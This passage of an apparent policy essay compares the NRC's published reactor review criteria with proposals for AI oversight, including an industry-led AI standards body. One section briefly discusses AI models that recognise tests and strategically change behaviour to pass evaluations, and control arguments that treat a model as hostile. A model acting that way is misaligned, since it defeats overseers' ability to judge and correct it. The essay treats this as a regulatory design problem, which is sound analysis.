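That is a good reason to avoid fixed pass marks, but written criteria are still needed. Someone has to decide how often a developer must retest, which warning signs should lead it to restrict a model, and who checks that it did. The NRC's quality assurance rules already contain criteria of this type. Process criteria also have a weakness, which Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case makes clear. A developer can follow a sound process and still produce a dangerous model, and a reviewer who certified only the process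 would have no ground for refusing it.

### What happened to the FINRA-style proposal

The government version of the plan stalled within about two months. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together, but other companies objected. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

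A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch a body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, appears not to have launched by early December. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce them.

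李 reports in a Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, that as of September a working group had not decided whether the planned AI safety body should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The body would write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to entry and leave competitors, especially developers of open models, with little say in the standards.

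At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls on models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

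Auditors need a standard to audit against, as law professor Stavros Gadinis had pointed out two weeks earlier about California's newly registered AI auditors. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI lacks a written standard, with independent auditors to check that each lab meets it. He would not give the job to a federal agency, because a June 2026 Supreme Court decision left almost every agency answerable to the White House. He prefers the model of international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a committee to write them in 1973, and in 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it.

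Independence therefore took 28 years, a long time to wait for AI. Nguyen and colleagues would require it from the start, with no industry funding for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The three companies' plan, as reported, lacks the public supervision that FINRA has. The plan could produce published criteria sooner than Congress will, but the companies under review would have a large role in writing them.

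### Whether safety engineering is the right source

Some AI safety researchers reject the comparison with reactors and aircraft altogether. Safety engineers mostly deal with machines with many parts, each of which they understand and can test. The difficulty is managing that complexity so that the whole machine rarely fails under realistic conditions. An AI system may consist of one model and some fairly simple software around it, and nobody fully understands the model. The most important dangers also involve an adversary, either a person trying to misuse the model or the model itself. On this view, a regulator would learn more from organizations that guard against disloyal employees than from those that license power plants.

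Publishing the criteria makes the problem worse. A valve behaves the same way whether or not the NRC publishes its acceptance criteria, but a developer can train a model to do well on a published test. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize the test and behave differently during it. Buhl and colleagues warn that systems may strategically change their behavior to pass evaluations, so behavioral evidence alone could become hard to rely on.

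Nuclear regulators do consider adversaries. For example, the SRP now includes guidance on cyber security programs. But those attackers are people, not parts of the reactor, and the reactor does not help them. Engineers have tried to adapt safety cases to security, though this work is still experimental.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes the opposite position, that AI safety cases should learn more from safety assurance, the discipline of showing that a system is acceptably safe. Buhl and colleagues describe some of its established practices. The reviewer presumes a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer starts the case during design and keeps checking after release that its assumptions hold. For example, a developer that claimed a safeguard blocks a certain share of harmful requests would measure the actual share. These practices are useful whether a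 failure comes from a worn part or a hostile user.

A regulator could also publish its criteria but keep some of the test tasks secret and change them between reviews. That protects against a developer training a model for the test. It protects less against a model that can tell when it is being tested, so reviewers would also need evidence from the model's internal workings, which researchers cannot yet interpret reliably.

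Developers may be able to make a case without that evidence by assuming that the model is hostile and showing that monitoring and restrictions would stop it anyway. Researchers call this a control argument. Some defenders of this approach think it could reduce the risk from quite powerful models to a few percent, which is far above the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Methods from safety engineering would not close that gap, but a regulator that wrote acceptance criteria for control arguments would have to state publicly how much risk it would accept.

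## What the NRC's own record shows

The NRC has reviewed reactors against published criteria for half a century, long enough to check some of what supporters and critics of written guidance assume. The evidence comes from one serious accident, several designs that did not fit the guidance, and a presidential order to rewrite the rules. None of these cleanly compares a regulator that had written guidance with a similar one that did not.

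### Compliance and safety at Three Mile Island

The SRP was less than four years old on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the second Three Mile Island reactor and cooling water began to escape. Operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency flow that was replacing the lost water. Part of the core melted. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and it reported that October.

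The Kemeny Commission found that the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It traced the operators' mistakes to weak training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Eighteen months before the accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake after a similar valve stuck open, but nobody clearly warned the Three Mile Island crew.

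The commission also criticized the NRC's whole approach to regulation. It argued that the rules had become so long and complex that they could themselves harm safety, because companies and officials spent immense effort on compliance and came to equate it with safety. Its best example was the relief valve, which the NRC did not class as "safety-related" because operators could close a second valve behind it. The NRC did not class the second valve as safety-related either, because the relief valve stood in front of it, so neither valve got the scrutiny that the label would have brought.

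The NRC responded partly by adding material to the 1981 edition of the SRP. The additions addressed the complaint about what reviewers had overlooked but did little to address the one about volume. The industry followed another of the commission's recommendations by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants against standards of excellence and circulates lessons from incidents.

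Engineers also had a way to look for dangers that weren't on any list. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes how a 1975 government study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and harm of different chains of failures. The study drew attention to unlikely sequences as well as the standard accidents that designers already had to consider. It had serious gaps, including uncertain data on equipment reliability, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979, but the method now supports much of the NRC's newer guidance.

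No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. But training, control rooms, inspections and risk analysis all changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the SRP.

The commission's warning applies almost unchanged to AI. Reviewers would need time to look beyond their list of dangerous capabilities, and regular incident reports from models already in use.

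### Reactors that did not fit the handbook

The staff wrote the SRP for large light-water reactors, and since then companies have proposed small reactors, reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt, and reactors meant to run with few or no operators on site. The staff first responded by adapting the SRP to one design at a time. NuScale's small reactor uses ordinary water, but the water circulates through the core without pumps. The staff sorted the SRP's sections into those they could use unchanged, those they had to rewrite and those that did not apply. They published the rewritten sections in 2016 as a "design-specific review standard", before NuScale submitted its application.

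That worked for a design similar to existing plants. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) warns that tailoring a set of requirements to every new technology would be a "huge undertaking". The NRC's second remedy was therefore to publish a method that applicants can use for many designs. In Regulatory Guide 1.233, issued in June 2020, the staff endorsed a procedure the industry had developed with the Department of Energy. An applicant first uses a probabilistic risk assessment to identify the accidents the plant must withstand. It then classifies equipment by how much safety depends on it and gives the most important equipment stricter treatment. Finally, it checks that the plant has enough independent layers of protection to make up for mistakes in the analysis.

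Some companies found the procedure excessive. Oklo, which was developing a very small reactor, considered it needlessly complicated for its design and submitted a more traditional safety analysis. The NRC agreed to review it, but ended the review in 2022 because Oklo had not adequately answered requests for information. Oklo could depart from the guide, but it still had to supply the evidence. The National Academies judged the NRC's overall approach reasonably flexible.

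Congress told the NRC to write an optional set of rules for any type of reactor by the end of 2027, and the agency has since finished them as 10 CFR Part 53. When a question cannot wait for a new rule or a revised guide, the staff issue interim guidance, which they can later add to permanent documents.

Two studies suggest how much work a new technology can make for the people who maintain guidance. For the first, the NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to find out whether the NRC's Regulatory Guides could accommodate AI in nuclear plants. Researchers asked whether AI could be used within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave reviewers enough help to evaluate it. They identified 71 guides with potential gaps and grouped them into eight categories, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine.

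The largest category concerned periodic testing and monitoring, which many guides assume a person will do. Others covered calculations made with machine learning, software in safety systems, and the training of operators whose jobs AI might change. The binding regulations caused fewer problems, because most require a result without specifying who or what must produce it. The exceptions included rules on modeling emergency cooling and metal fracture, which require physics-based models. The institute suggested that writing new guides on common issues, such as the quality of training data, might be more practical than amending each old one.

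The potential gaps show that detailed guidance can contain assumptions its writers had no reason to notice at the time. Their count is not a failure rate, because a guide with a potential gap may still work in use.

The second study concerned a much smaller change. Fuel makers wanted to introduce fuels that tolerate accident conditions better, mostly in existing reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Screening Review* records that members of this industry group examined Part 50 and selected parts of the SRP and Regulatory Guides in 2017, then the appendices, the remaining SRP sections and the reactor-related guides in 2018. Even a new fuel for an old type of reactor required a search through almost all the guidance. In July 2026 the NRC was still proposing changes to its rules for such fuels and for uranium enriched beyond 5 percent.

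An AI regulator could copy the NRC's practice of publishing a general method and adding interim guidance when something new appears, but not the content of Regulatory Guide 1.233. Nobody can yet estimate how likely a model is to fail the way engineers can for pumps and valves.

### What reviews cost and why they run long

NuScale's first design review is the usual example of a slow, expensive review, and the review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is the usual example of a fast one. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on its application. For TerraPower, the NRC staff finished the safety review about nine months earlier than first planned, and the Commission authorized the construction permit in March 2026.

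| | NuScale, first design | NuScale, more powerful version | TerraPower, Kemmerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval sought | Design certification | Standard design approval | Construction permit |
| NRC accepted the application | March 2017 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Staff finished the safety review | August 2020 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Length of review | 41 months | 22 months | 18 months |
| State of the design | Essentially complete | Essentially complete | Preliminary |

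The first and last columns are a poor comparison. TerraPower applied for a construction permit, which requires only a general description of the reactor, and it must still obtain an operating license before it can load fuel. NuScale asked the NRC to settle nearly the whole design in advance. The NRC also did not turn its approval of NuScale's first design into a certification rule until January 2023.

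A fairer comparison is between NuScale's first review and its second, which took about half as long for a related design. This suggests that much of the original delay came from unfamiliarity, since by the second review the company knew what the staff would ask and the staff knew the reactor. The first safety evaluation report recorded part of that knowledge, but the dates don't show how much the documents helped.

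Dave and colleagues, citing the NRC's own review of lessons learned, attribute much of the first delay to a design that kept changing. For example, NuScale redesigned valves in the emergency cooling system, and staff had to repeat work. Better guidance would not have prevented that. Other delays came from the guidance or how staff used it. The NRC had not clearly defined a "credible" event, so its staff and NuScale spent time arguing over which events the design had to address, a problem that called for more precise guidance. Specialists also reviewed separate chapters in isolation, as can happen with any handbook organized by chapter, and this made it harder to judge a design whose safety depended on several systems working together.

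An approval that covers too much detail can also cause delay, as it did in the construction of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owner, Southern Nuclear, needed nearly 200 license amendments while building them. In at least one case the approved design included a whole document, so even editing its bibliography required an amendment. The NRC now says that it applied this requirement to far more information than it would today. But according to the National Academies, Vogtle ran late and over budget partly because the builders discovered during construction that they had to modify the design significantly.

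Loosening such controls has its own risk. NRC staff warned in 2012 that a company might be able to change some equipment meant for severe accidents, or take it permanently out of service, without first asking the NRC. The July 2026 proposal would give owners more freedom to change certified designs, but it would require them to consider all severe accidents when deciding whether a change needs approval.

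NRC fees are usually the smaller part of what an applicant spends on licensing. The National Academies estimate that the fees for a major license come to many tens of millions of dollars, while the tests, analyses and documents the applicant must produce cost many hundreds of millions. An applicant would have to do some of that work anyway to build a working reactor.

This limits what automation could save. Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents working for the applicant and the regulator exchange questions and answers through a shared, recorded channel, while people keep control of decisions important to safety. They analyzed 1,236 documents from NRC files and built a working pilot. From a reconstructed baseline of $89 million and 42 months, they project that their system would cut the cost to between $21 million and $44 million and the time to 15 months. They project that AI agents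 without the shared channel would take 21 months and cost at least $54 million. They did not measure savings in an actual licensing review. Even the largest projected saving, $68 million, is small compared with what NuScale spent.

Guerra and Khlaaf object to a related use of AI, drafting licensing documents. They argue that an applicant writes these documents to understand the plant, weigh alternatives and explain why it is safe, and that text from a language model serves none of those purposes. Their objection resembles the Kemeny Commission's, since a company could produce everything the reviewer asks for without thinking hard about safety. The objection applies less to a system that finds missing information or checks whether two chapters agree.

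Even an 18-month review like Kemmerer's would span several frontier model releases. The more useful finding for AI is that reviews run long when a design changes partway through, so a regulator should review a fixed version of a model.

### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 rewrite

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The NRC was to work with the White House budget office and the NRC's own Department of Government Efficiency team. It had nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) adds that the revisions must include fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months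 for decisions on construction and operation.

The NRC issued the centerpiece of its licensing overhaul late, on July 1, 2026, as a proposed rule of more than 550 pages. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that the regulations had not kept pace with technology or the country's energy needs. He also called exemptions, the usual way around an unsuitable rule, inefficient and unpredictable, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC estimates that the rule would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year.

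The proposal would give applicants some of the freedom with binding regulations that they already have with the SRP. A company now generally needs an exemption to depart from a regulation. Under the proposal, it could offer its own acceptance criteria in place of many prescriptive requirements and justify a departure from the General Design Criteria within its application. For example, the turbine bypass section of the SRP relies on two of those criteria, so a reviewer might have to judge an alternative to the criterion itself as well as an alternative way of meeting it.

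Regulatory Guides would become more important as a result. Along with the proposal, the NRC published a draft guide that sets data-based thresholds for deciding which accidents a design must address and how strictly, and another on how closely applicants must study a site. The agency would also let plant owners change some analytical methods without prior approval if it has approved their process for checking computer models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI developers.

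Guerra and Khlaaf published their criticism of the order in November 2025, before most of these details were known. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators, and that governments are reducing the regulators' independence in the name of an AI race. In their view, this will distort cost-benefit judgments until society accepts more radiation risk than it otherwise would. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms meant to power their data centers.

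They were especially worried about two principles of radiation protection. One is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The other requires companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Guerra and Khlaaf say that critics of these principles have no well-tested replacements for them. A separate NRC proposal of July 2026 partly confirms their concern. It would remove the second principle from the regulations but keep the dose limits, which are based on the first, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). NRC officials say the second principle has led to excessive caution and open-ended, subjective demands at very low doses.

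The agency has moved faster on reactors that another part of the government has already authorized. The order required it to create a quick route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had tested and shown to work safely, and to consider only the new risks of commercial use. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) carries the agency's October announcement of the final rule, the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The NRC had received 136 separate comments on the rule.

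The rule is more cautious than the order's wording. An applicant may cite the earlier authorization as evidence, but it must show how that evidence satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards. In response to comments, the agency clarified that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. It then issued interim staff guidance on November 23, with a guide to the basic NRC requirements that companies should consider while they are still working with the other departments. Its use is voluntary, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

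Outside scrutiny is also changing. The order called for cutting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum needed to fulfill its legal duties. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on novel designs and other matters important to safety. The committee's chairman supported the change. The NRC used a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless the agency receives significant objections.

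The order's 18-month deadline passed on November 23 with the main licensing rule unfinished. Nieh had said in July that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The SRP is therefore still in use as of early December, although staff will have to revise any section whose underlying regulation changes.

Because its guidance was published, the NRC had to set out each change and its reasons, so outsiders could compare the old text with the new and object. This did not protect the agency from a president who wanted different rules. An AI regulator could expect the same limited protection, and would need it sooner, because it would be reviewing some of the companies whose demand for electricity now adds to the pressure on the NRC.
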